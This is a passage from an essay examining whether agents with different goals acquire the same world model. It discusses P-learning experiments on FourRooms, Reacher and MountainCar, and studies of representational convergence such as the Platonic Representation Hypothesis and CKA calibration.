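The most serious obstacle to using these theorems to support the sameness claim is that they require both agents to face the same task family. A painter who never cuts hay needs only two notes, one for low cloud and one for the other three skies. A haymaker who never paints also needs two, but one is for the red and clear skies and the other is for the cloudy ones. Wentworth's theorem applies to the handyman who does both jobs. His three notes contain everything the painter and the haymaker need, but this doesn't make their notes alike. The painter's notes also wouldn't be enough for cutting hay, so they don't support the sufficiency claim.

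Even if doing well at a hundred goals requires knowing the full transition rule, doing well at any one of them may require only a small part of it. Richens and colleagues themselves say that determining the whole rule requires the best policies for several goals.

When memory is short, an agent with many goals may not remember the same things as an agent with only one of those goals. Suppose someone tosses three fair coins, and an agent that can remember only "heads" or "tails" will later have to say how one of them landed. If it doesn't know which coin it will have to name, it should remember the result that most of the coins showed, which is right about each coin 75% of the time. Remembering one particular coin would be right only two thirds of the time on average. But if three agents each care about a different coin, each should remember its own coin and will always be right. As *Natural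 Abstraction* notes, a summary can be best for a mixture of goals without being best for any of them. However, if one summary is at least as good as another for every single goal, it is also at least as good for any mixture of them.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study agents with a single goal. They consider an observer who initially knows nothing about a world with S states and A actions. They prove that learning the best policy for any reward that varies between states gives the observer exactly S log₂ A bits of information about the world. In a house with ten rooms and four actions in each, this is 20 bits, whether the agent wants to be in the kitchen or the library.

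This is because every policy is best in an equal share of the possible worlds, since swapping the effects of actions can turn any world where one policy is best into a world where another is. Exact ties, such as two doors that are equally good for reaching the exit, occur in a negligible share of worlds. Two policies that give the same amount of information can still tell us different things. The kitchen policy shows which action is best for getting to the kitchen, while the library policy shows this for the library. Both leave most of the world undetermined, since the full transition rule for this house has 360 probabilities that are free to vary.

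One way to bridge the gap would be to show that different goals create the same subgoals, so that each agent in effect faces the same task family. The agents would also have to give those tasks similar weight or be almost perfect. Suppose one handyman paints on 99 days out of 100 and cuts hay on the other, while a second does the reverse. On Nayebi's measure, regret on a single task can't exceed 1, so each could always get the rarer job wrong and still have an average regret of no more than 0.01. The first could then keep only the painter's notes and the second only the haymaker's. Facing the same tasks forces them to remember the same distinctions only as their regret approaches zero.

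An agent that is unsure of its future goals may also need to prepare for many tasks. A company that may change its business is in much the same position as a handyman who doesn't know tomorrow's job. But a factory manager and a bird-watcher would still prepare for different futures, and so for different task families.

Engineers could produce agreement more directly by training several systems on the same wide range of tasks and giving them different goals only afterwards. If the systems became good enough at those tasks and kept no distinctions the tasks didn't require, Nayebi's result would apply to their memories. But they would agree because each had learned to serve many goals, so their agreement would not be a reason to expect the same of agents that had only ever pursued one.

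## Experiments with agents trained on different goals

Comparing agents trained on different goals tests the claim that almost every goal requires the same knowledge of the world more directly than studying one agent with many goals. Letcher and colleagues come close to such a test. They trained two agents in the same simulated valley, one with goals about position and the other with goals about velocity, and worked out the transition rule implied by each agent's learned values. The two rules were nearly identical. How much this shows depends on the method used to derive a transition rule from an agent's values.

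### From values back to a world

Q-learning, a standard way to train a model-free agent, relies on the equation that links Q-values to the transition rule P and the reward. The agent acts in a world where P is fixed and adjusts its Q-values until the two sides of the equation agree. *P-learning*, the method that Letcher and colleagues introduce, instead holds the trained agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward fixed, and adjusts a guess at P until the two sides agree as closely as possible. The result is the transition rule most consistent with the agent's values, which may not be the true one. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) had already extracted dynamics by rearranging the same equation, but only for a single goal in a world without chance.

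In that equation, r(s') + γV(s') is the value of arriving in state s', or the arrival value for short. In the house with honey in the pantry, the arrival value is 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.729 for the library. If the agent values the left door at 0.9, the door must lead to the kitchen. If it values the door at 0.843, and only these two rooms are possible, the door must lead to the library one time in three, because 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.729 = 0.843.

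For an agent whose only goal is the exit, both rooms have an arrival value of 0.81, so any split of probability between them fits the agent's values. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world, the basic version of P-learning ends up at whichever of the best-fitting models is closest to its starting guess. If the researcher's starting guess is that the left door leads to the kitchen 70% of the time and to the library 30% of the time, P-learning will keep those probabilities, because the exit values fit them as well as any others.

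### How many goals are enough

In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough to determine the whole transition rule if no two states have the same arrival value. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost all reward functions meet this condition. If every state gets a reward drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any two states have the same arrival value is zero.

The agent's values also have to be accurate enough to tell the states apart. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof guarantees a perfect model if the errors are smaller than about a tenth of the smallest gap between arrival values. Once the errors reach half the gap, no method can guarantee one. If the arrival values are scattered at random between 0 and 1, the smallest gap averages about 0.0002 with 68 states and about a trillionth with a million states. So even if one goal determines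 a large world in principle, we may learn little from that about what anyone could extract from a real agent.

When actions have uncertain results, the theorem requires at least as many goals as states. The goals must also *span* the state space, which means that weighted combinations of them can produce any other reward function. Fewer goals are needed if each action has only a few possible results. For example, if we know which five states an action might lead to, four generic goals are enough.

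Letcher and colleagues also prove that in an uncertain world a single goal isn't enough in general, even if we know the agent's values for every possible policy and every discount factor. Suppose a traveller boards a ferry that goes to one of three islands and never returns. The islands pay 1, 2 and 3 coins a day for ever. If the ferry is equally likely to go to each, the traveller can expect 2 coins a day. The same is true if it goes to the middle-paying island half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. Changing the discount factor multiplies the value of all three islands by the same amount, and no policy can get the traveller off an island, so the two ferries have equal value under every policy and discount factor. For any three payments, some change in the probabilities leaves the average the same. But a second goal, such as reaching the middle-paying island, would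 distinguish the ferries, because the first has a one in three chance of going there and the second has a one in two chance.

### Rooms, a robot arm and a car

Letcher and colleagues first tried P-learning on FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares divided into four rooms. They extracted a model and used it to plan routes that reached new targets while avoiding forbidden squares, which the agent had never had to do.

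| Version of the grid | What a move does | Training goals | Plans made with the extracted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Goes one square in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes the chosen way half the time, and veers left or right a quarter of the time each | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, but four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

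The teleporting result is better than the theorem guarantees, since the theorem would require 68 goals. In the windy version, the researchers told the extraction program that a move could only take the agent to a neighbouring square or leave it in place, which cut the possible results of each move from 68 to 5. The number of goals needed also seems to depend on details like these. *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, a poster about an earlier version of the work, describes another four-room grid with 68 states, where 40 goals gave a perfect model, but 35 gave inefficient plans and 30 gave dangerous ones.

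The second experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Its state consists of the two joint angles and how fast they are changing. The agent practised four goals, each to bring its fingertip close to a different point at distance 1 from the shoulder, and got a reward only on arrival. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside this model for three goals the agent had never practised: reaching a point twice as far from the shoulder, holding a particular pair of angles, and turning both joints at a particular speed. All three policies were close to optimal in the real simulation. The last result is the most surprising, since none of the training rewards depended on speed.

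They also trained networks of 42 different sizes on the same four goals, and found that better-performing networks yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. This supports the premise that success requires knowledge. The experiment doesn't test whether different goals lead to the same knowledge, because all the networks had the same goals.

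### Two agents in one valley

In MountainCar, the third environment, a car starts in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the side. To get out, it has to roll back and forth until it has enough momentum. The state is the car's position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. The agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing. One agent trained on four position goals, spaced evenly along the track. As with the arm, the model extracted from it was good enough to plan for new goals, such as reaching a high speed or climbing the hill without going fast.

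Letcher and colleagues trained a second agent on four velocity goals instead, extracted its model, and compared it with the first agent's. The normalised squared difference between the two models was 0.00017, while their difference from the true transition rule was 0.0072. Taking square roots, the models were about six and a half times closer to each other than to the true rule. They conclude that agents "with widely different objectives can secretly encode similar models".

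The position goals and the velocity goals had no reward in common, so the result goes beyond theorems that assume both agents face the same task family. But position and velocity are the only two variables in this world, and each goal depends on both. A driver trying to reach the top of the hill has to know how fast the car is going, and one trying to go fast has to know where the car is, because the slope depends on it. The two agents therefore needed the same knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that agents acquire the same knowledge when their goals require it, but it can't show whether they would do so otherwise. The arm's success with speed goals has a similar explanation, since an agent can't predict where its fingertip will be without accounting for how fast the joints are turning.

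Each agent also had several goals, probably more than four. Letcher and colleagues used hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever the agent reached instead. In its standard form, this gives the agent practice at a great many goals. The experiment therefore compared two agents that each had many goals, and a factory whose only goal is to make bicycles is not obviously like either of them.

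The shared error is a bigger worry. If the two models had unrelated errors of 0.0072 each, the expected squared difference between them would be the sum of the two, 0.0144. The actual difference was about 85 times smaller, so nearly all of the error is common to both models, and they agree with each other better than with the truth.

The two models may agree partly because of how they were extracted. Letcher and colleagues used the same kind of network for both, and built it to predict the current state plus a change that starts close to zero. Over a single step, this is already a decent prediction. If they normalised the squared error by the variance of the next state, as is common, a model in which the car never moved would have an error of about 0.006 for position, which is no worse than the extracted models. The extracted models must contain more than this, since they can be used to plan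 a route, but their shared starting assumption could account for much of the agreement.

The agents themselves could also have made the same mistakes. Both cars started at rest near the bottom of the valley, so both agents probably had little experience of extreme positions and speeds, while the extraction covered the whole range evenly. The shared error would then reflect a real gap in both agents' knowledge. That would give some support to the claim that almost every goal requires the same knowledge, though the gap would come from similar experience rather than from the goals.

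Two further experiments would help to separate these explanations. One is to extract a model from an untrained agent. If that model also resembles the other two, the resemblance is little evidence of what the agents learned. The other is to extract the two trained agents' models with networks built in different ways and check whether the models are still similar.

### Almost all reward functions, and almost any goal

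The theorem about a single goal covers "almost all" reward functions, but that may leave out simple goals, such as getting out of a house, that attach no reward to individual rooms. In the FourRooms experiment with one goal, Letcher and colleagues made the goal worth 1 and subtracted a random number between 0 and 1 from the reward of every square. Each of the 68 squares therefore had its own reward, which ensured that no two had the same arrival value. In an earlier draft, they wrote that dense rewards, which vary from state to state, force an agent that learns Q-values to encode the world model, "while sparse rewards may not". With a sparse reward, one can still recover a coarse model that groups together states of equal value.

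Like random noise, a reward that fades smoothly with distance from a target can prevent ties. Letcher and colleagues prove that it does so in a finite deterministic world for almost every position of the target. Many real goals are a bit like this, since being nearer is often better. However, the proof assumes that different states are always at different points in the space where distance is measured, so every feature of the world has to affect how near the agent is to its target.

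Irrelevant features break this condition. Suppose the house has ten rooms, and its wallpaper cycles through ten colours whatever the agent does. Each combination of room and colour is a state, so there are 100 states, and a randomly drawn reward function assigns a different number to each. A goal that ignores the wallpaper uses only ten numbers, one for each room. Such goals make up a zero share of all reward functions, because a random draw has no chance of giving exactly the same number to all ten states of a room. Yet nearly everyone's goals ignore many features like the wallpaper.

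If the agent's reward and behaviour both ignore colour, two states that differ only in colour have the same arrival value. P-learning then can't recover how the colour changes, however many such goals the agent has. So the theorems establish sameness of knowledge only where the goals together depend on everything in the world, and the sameness claim is most in doubt where they don't.

Goals with symmetries leave out distinctions in a similar way. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to find the goal in a maze with six forks on the way. The networks had the same architecture except for their final layers, and both solved the maze. Many places in the maze were equivalent, meaning that if certain directions were swapped, reaching the goal from one place became the same problem as reaching it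 from another. The first network learned values, and its internal activity was very similar in equivalent places. The second learned a policy directly, and its activity was similar in places where the best move was the same.

Halvagal and colleagues tested whether the difference came from how the networks collected their data by training another value-learning network that collected data as the policy learner did. It behaved like the first value learner. So even agents with the same goal in the same world can organise what they know differently, depending on how they learn. They may still have had the same information, because a network can represent two places similarly and still tell them apart.

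### Information the agent doesn't use

The arm's extracted model was good enough for speed goals, but the agent had not learned to reach them. The researchers extracted the model, and a separate program planned with it. The agent can only look up which action has the highest Q-value for a goal it has practised. It is like someone who has memorised a railway timetable and could work out roughly how far apart the stations are, but may never have done so. The Reacher result therefore supports the sufficiency claim for an agent with several goals if "world model" includes whatever an outsider could calculate from the agent's values, but gives less support if the agent must be able to plan with the model.

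There is some evidence that value functions respond sensibly to facts about the world. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent in a game where collecting a diamond usually requires tools such as a pickaxe. The researchers made small changes to what the agent saw and recorded how its predicted value changed. They found that the value function distinguished a diamond that was present from one the agent could get. But this difference affects the agent's reward, so we would expect the agent to learn it whether or not almost every goal requires the same knowledge of the world.

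A stricter test is to change the information inside the network and see whether its output changes. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) does this with networks trained to simulate Atari games. It first looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a quantity such as the ball's position, then pushes the activity along that direction by different amounts. If bigger pushes produce bigger changes in the network's predictions, the network is using the information. The same test on the MountainCar agents could show whether the velocity learner uses its information about position to choose actions.

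### A test with something to ignore

MountainCar would be a better test of the sameness claim with a second car. Suppose a red car and a blue car are in separate valleys of different shapes. Two agents see both cars and can drive both, but one is rewarded only for what the red car does and the other only for what the blue car does. Both train on the same recorded experience, so neither has the advantage of more data. After training, researchers measure how well each agent's network can predict the motion of each car, and compare the results with those of an untrained network.

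If almost every goal requires the same knowledge, the red car's agent should know as much about the blue car as the blue car's agent does. If goals determine what agents learn, it should know little more than the untrained network. A simple program trained to read the blue car's position and velocity from the network's internal activity would test this better than P-learning, because accurate values for the red car's goals don't depend on where the blue car is. The experimenters should also vary the size of the networks, since a large one might keep information about the blue car just because it has room.

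Engineers study part of this problem because they want robots and game-playing agents to cope with *distractors*, such as moving backgrounds irrelevant to the task. Their work suggests that what information an agent keeps depends heavily on what its training rewards. *Breaking Habits* (2025) notes that networks trained to produce policies and values learn to ignore variables that they don't need for either. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) warns that the discarded features may be essential for other tasks. If so, the agent's model would be insufficient for those tasks and would differ from the model of an agent that had needed those features.

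But many agents don't learn from reward alone. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), a large study of agents in distracting environments, explains that learning what to represent from reward alone is hard in complex tasks, so researchers add other objectives, such as predicting the agent's own next internal state. Some methods train the network to redraw the whole picture it has seen. According to *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), this doesn't train the network to discard distractors, and agents trained this way perform poorly when there are many distractors. Two agents trained to redraw the same scene might well learn about both cars, whatever their goals. Their models would then be alike because they shared a second objective unrelated to their goals.

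*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) comes closer to the measurements that the two-car test needs. It describes a model that can be told which object matters, and uses simple programs to read physical quantities from the model's internal states. The quantities relevant to the task remain readable as the number and difficulty of distractors increase. Testing the sameness claim would also require measuring the quantities that matter only to a different task.

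A defender of the argument from shared knowledge could object that separate valleys are artificial, because in a rich world few things are completely irrelevant to each other. Engineers face the same difficulty. Task Informed Abstractions, a method from 2021, divides what an agent sees into a part for the task and a part for the distractors, and gives the policy only the first. As *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* explains, this works when the two parts evolve independently but fails when they interact. The two-car test could address the objection by joining the valleys so that the cars sometimes collide. If the red car's agent learned nearly everything about the blue car once collisions were even slightly common, results from separate valleys would be a poor guide to a rich world. If it learned only when the blue car was about to get in the way, its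 model would still depend on its goal.

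## Whether networks trained on different objectives represent the world alike

Researchers have also compared networks that learned from photographs and text, covering far more networks than the experiments with cars and robot arms did. Many of these networks had different *training objectives*, the scores that training adjusts a network to improve, such as how often it names the object in a photograph or how well it predicts the next word of a text. A training objective isn't quite a goal, because it scores the network's answers instead of ranking states of the world, but it determines what a network gains by learning.

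*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim on this question, that networks with different objectives, designs and training data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the reality that produces them.

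### Measuring likeness

A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for that input. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether inputs that have similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. Comparing the lists number by number would be pointless, because nothing makes the fifth number in one network's list correspond to the fifth in the other's.

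The simplest measure counts shared nearest neighbours. Each photograph has one group of neighbours in network A, the k photographs with the closest lists, and another in network B. The score is the fraction of the k neighbours that the two groups share, averaged over all the photographs. If the groups share three of ten neighbours on average, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) on n photographs, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 photographs.

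*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs, however far apart. First shift each network's lists so that every position averages zero over the inputs. Then multiply the lists for inputs i and j position by position and add up the products. This gives a similarity Aᵢⱼ in one network and Bᵢⱼ in the other, and

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if one table of similarities is a positive multiple of the other. The two measures can disagree. If two networks both place ships far from birds but differ in which ships they place close together, they will share few neighbours, but their CKA will be close to 1 because the gap between ships and birds dominates both tables.

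Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could do more of a standard set of visual tasks agreed more about which images were neighbours. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. The highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, though this is about sixteen times what chance would give. Huh and colleagues say it is an open question whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

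### Why many tasks might lead to one representation

Huh and colleagues explain the trend partly by the number of tasks. A representation that works for a hundred tasks also works for any ten of them, but many that work for the ten would fail at one of the other ninety. Each new task can only shrink the set of adequate representations, so networks trained on many tasks have fewer ways to differ. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and that networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

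This argument doesn't imply that networks trained on different sets of tasks will resemble each other. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might not converge. A system that predicts protein shapes may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane, and either might do better with a shortcut that ignores most of reality. Nayebi's result about agents' memories is similarly limited, applying only when both agents face the same tasks.

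Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. A *contrastive* network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. In an idealised world, the best such network gives observations a and b a similarity that equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a,b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If gulls appear near fishing boats five times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. Suppose every event produces its own photograph and its own sentence. The photographs then occur together at the same rates as the events behind them, and so do the sentences, so a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on sentences end up with the same similarities.

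Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and Huh and colleagues found closer agreement when they used more detailed captions. The proof explains how agents with different senses could come to represent the world alike, but both of its networks have the same objective, so it doesn't cover agents that are trying to do different things.

### How much the objective matters

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested the effect of the objective on 64 vision networks. Supervised networks learn to name what is in a picture, image-text networks learn to match pictures with captions, and self-supervised networks learn from pictures alone, for instance by filling in hidden parts. The researchers used CKA to measure how alike every pair of networks was on each of 23 collections of images. They then checked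 whether pairs that were relatively alike on one collection, such as flowers, were also relatively alike on another, such as medical images.

Pairs of networks that were relatively alike on one collection tended to be relatively alike on another, with an average correlation of 0.756 between collections. This consistency depended more on the networks' objectives than on their design or size. It was highest among self-supervised networks and lowest between supervised and image-text networks. On a map that placed similar networks close together, all the image-text networks and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate clusters.

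Good performance didn't reliably indicate similar representations either. On varied photographs, many pairs of networks did well despite low similarity, perhaps because a picture's background offers several ways to guess what is in it. On collections limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers, no two networks that did well differed greatly. This fits the argument from many tasks, since a task that only a few features can solve leaves less room for networks to differ.

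Ciernik and colleagues compared existing networks, so they couldn't change the objective and keep everything else the same. For example, only image-text networks had trained on the largest datasets, which may account for some of the differences. In one case, Huh and colleagues made a more direct comparison, between the same network before and after its objective changed. CLIP, an image-text network, shared more neighbours with language models than other vision networks did, but it shared fewer than before after further training to classify pictures.

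### Likeness by chance

Larger networks can look more alike just because of their size, not because of what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this can happen. First, CKA tends to rise by chance when representations vary in many independent directions. If 1,024 photographs are randomly paired with the wrong captions, and one layer varies in effectively 100 directions and the other in 400, their CKA will still average √(100 × 400)/1,023, or about 0.2. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

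To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recorded the highest score each time. They then set a threshold, τ, that a score would exceed by chance only about 5% of the time. The calibrated version of a score s is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

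You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that CKA differs from the neighbour count both in covering larger distances and in being sensitive to exact ones. They instead compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the inputs together. They found that more capable networks generally had more links in common, even after calibration, and concluded that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the neighbour count.

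Shi and colleagues also argue that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold depends on the layers that are most alike by chance, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small language model's highest CKA with a vision network is 0.4 and its threshold is 0.1, while a large model's are 0.5 and 0.3. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the large model looks less similar to the vision network than the small one.

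In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though three model sizes are too few to establish a trend. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. But in the BLOOMZ family, larger models had higher CKA and more shared neighbours at middle depth only when the researchers cut off extreme values first. Without that step, larger models scored lower on both measures. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, and even the evidence for local convergence depends on such choices of method.

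The neighbour score also depends on how many pictures are compared. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the typical score for a vision network and a language model fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. A picture's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection, so agreement on them requires finer distinctions. Two networks might both group a picture with other harbours at low tide but differ in which of a hundred such pictures they place nearest to it.

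Shi and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified world and given enough data, networks trained on two different contrastive objectives rank pairs of inputs in the same order by distance, although the distances themselves differ. If the squared distance between two inputs is D under one objective, it is 2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))) under the other, where t is a fixed number that describes how strongly similar inputs occur together. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. However, both objectives reward a network for learning which observations go together. In real vision and language networks, distortions that preserve order in this way explained almost none of the differences between them that remained after a simple rescaling.

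### Untrained networks

Shuffling the inputs doesn't remove all the similarity that networks have before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models, and also tested untrained networks, whose internal settings were still random. The average CKA between networks was 0.864 for the untrained ones and 0.612 for the trained ones. The neighbour scores were 0.592 and 0.435 respectively. Usama and Chang conclude that the networks start out alike because their designs are alike, and that training makes them less so.

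With only 800 problems, chance probably inflates these CKA scores, as Gröger and colleagues showed it can. But chance can't explain the neighbour scores, since unrelated networks would score below 0.01. Untrained networks may agree because problems with similar wording are similar inputs, and they stay similar after passing through layers of similar design. Shuffling destroys this agreement along with any learned agreement, so comparing against shuffled data can't separate the two. High similarity between two language models is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same things.

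The fall in similarity also does not show that the trained models learned different things. Untrained networks can agree simply because both reflect the wording of their input, and trained networks can differ in many details even when both have learned that Paris is in France. The agreement between vision networks and language models is harder to explain without learning, because a photograph and its caption have no wording or pixels in common.

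Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike in their earlier layers than in their later ones. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple program could first detect whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity between the models, measured by CKA, averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models encode problems similarly but solve them differently. If so, the models may represent their inputs alike but use different knowledge to answer.

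### Different eyes, same objective

Unlike these networks, a world model is built to predict the results of actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied several world models in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. Each had a fixed vision network, which turned camera images into numbers, and a predictor, which learned what those numbers would be after an action. The researchers varied the vision network and trained the predictors on five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and handling a rope.

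After one pass through the training data, the predictors usually shared fewer neighbours with one another than did the vision networks supplying their input. After ten passes, they had often become more alike again, but they generally hadn't become more like their own vision networks, so the later agreement wasn't just copied from those networks. Predictors that used ResNet, an older vision network design, were the exception and stayed different from the rest. The predictors didn't become steadily more alike with longer training.

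Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters to connect them. One hybrid succeeded in the maze 90% of the time, compared with 100% for both original models. In a task where the agent had to get past a wall, the same hybrid succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. Two hybrids that took their first layers from a weaker model almost never got past the wall.

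These hybrids are better evidence of shared knowledge than a similarity score, because the second half of one predictor could use what the first half of another had computed. But every predictor had the same objective, to predict what the camera would show next. The experiment varied how the agents saw, whereas the MountainCar comparison varied the objective and kept the input the same.

### Accurate predictions without the law

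Networks could also become alike by all failing to learn the same thing. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of knowledge a network acquires when it learns to predict the paths of planets. If the network has learned Newton's mechanics, then given a little information about forces, it should predict other forces that obey his law. The network predicted orbits very accurately, but the forces it predicted followed a law that made no physical sense.

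*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even when networks were trained on as many as 20 billion tokens, the units of data they process, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain it. The paper instead examines the assumptions built into a network, which can favour one way of fitting the data over another.

Accurate prediction of familiar cases doesn't show that a network could serve a new goal. This is a problem for the sufficiency claim, the idea that a world model learned for one goal is good enough for any other. For example, someone who knows only the shape of Mars's orbit can predict where Mars will be next year, but not how a passing star would change that orbit. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their test adapted better to new tasks that depended on the same laws.

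Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a philosophical version of this objection. Suppose a network responds the same way to dogs and, in poor light, to horses. Its response could stand for "dog", with some mistakes, or for "dog or badly lit horse". If a second network responds the same way, their likeness doesn't settle what either response stands for. They suggest examining what a representation does for a network in a particular task. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that likeness between networks proves convergence on reality. It is a weaker objection to the sameness claim, because learners could share a world model that was wrong.

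### Shared pressures

The online essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) argues more modestly that learners form the same abstractions when they have similar data and face similar pressures, and may form different ones if either changes. Its analogy is with sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which had very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes because they all had to move fast through water. The shape also depended on having a backbone, so squid, which hunt in the same water, look quite different. One very common pressure on learners is to save space. An exact description of the atoms in an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but for many purposes a few numbers for its position and movement are enough.

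Image classifiers can agree with people about everyday pictures while relying on different abstractions. A classifier and a person agree about ordinary photographs of apples, but a change too slight for the person to notice can make the classifier answer "toaster". Researchers reduced this difference by training classifiers to give consistent answers when the same picture appeared at several resolutions. To make such a classifier mistake a cloud for a mountain, they had to add a dark outline that made the cloud look like a mountain to people too.

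A commenter replies that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, because every learner has to predict well and use time and memory efficiently. The commenter adds that if convergence required learners to share any more than this, the idea would be too weak to be worth caring about.

Even if those two pressures are universal, they don't affect every agent in the same way. The pressure to save memory gives the shipping company a reason to ignore dunlins and the bird-watcher a reason to ignore dockside cranes. For their abstractions to converge, the company and the bird-watcher would also have to be under pressure to predict the same things.

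### How different the objectives are

Most of the networks in these studies were trained on objectives that reward broad knowledge. Predicting the next word, filling in part of a picture and matching a picture with its caption are different tasks, but each involves such varied material that knowledge of almost any subject can help. Learning about tides or dunlins, for example, helps a language model predict text that mentions them.

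The networks' training data is also similar, since people took the photographs and wrote the text, mostly about things that interest people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want systems that resemble humans and favour designs that run well on the available hardware. These choices could make networks similar even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The narrowest goal in these comparisons is labelling pictures from a fixed list. Supervised networks, which are trained on this task, had the least consistent similarities in Ciernik and colleagues' study, and CLIP became less similar to language models when trained on it. Both results suggest that narrower objectives make networks less alike. But labelling a thousand or more kinds of thing is a broad task compared with getting one car up a hill, so these networks are weak evidence about agents with different goals.

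They are better evidence about agents that start as broad predictors and get their goals later, as many agents built on language models do. But CLIP's example suggests that further training for a narrower purpose could make even those agents less alike.

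## What it costs to model everything

Companies can afford to train language models on an enormous amount of text, so the training covers both tides and dunlins. A bird-watcher with one afternoon at the harbour has to be more selective about what to learn. Whether agents with different goals form the same world model therefore depends partly on how much time and money learning takes them.

An agent needs resources to gather knowledge by exploring, measuring or asking, to store it, and to compute with it when making a decision. One of these demands can be high while the others are low. Surveying the harbour channel takes a boat and several days, but the result fits on a page and a pilot can use it at a glance. The rules of chess take a few minutes to learn and little space to write down, but nobody could finish working out all their consequences.

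The storage and computation a world model needs can grow very fast. A full table of the transition rule for S states and A actions has S × S × A entries. Adding one yes-or-no fact, such as whether there are geese on the mudflats, doubles the number of states and makes the table four times as big. Ten such facts make it about a million times as big. If the facts don't affect one another, the agent can avoid this by keeping a small table for each. The number of possible plans also grows quickly with their length. An agent with four possible actions at each step has 65,536 possible sequences of eight actions.

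No agent can store everything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent is part of its world, so a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which wouldn't fit inside the agent. Even a much less detailed model may be too big. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which holds that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They argue that bigger computers don't solve this, because the world becomes more complex as computers grow. If they are right, agents will always have to choose what to remember.

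### Storms, tides and birds

Suppose three things about the harbour vary from day to day: whether a storm is coming, whether the tide will be high enough for a loaded ship, and whether the birds are on the near mudflat or the far one. Each is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others. The shipping company earns 6 for making the right decision about storms and 3 for making the right decision about the tide. The bird-watcher earns 6 for making the right decision about storms and 3 for going to the right mudflat.

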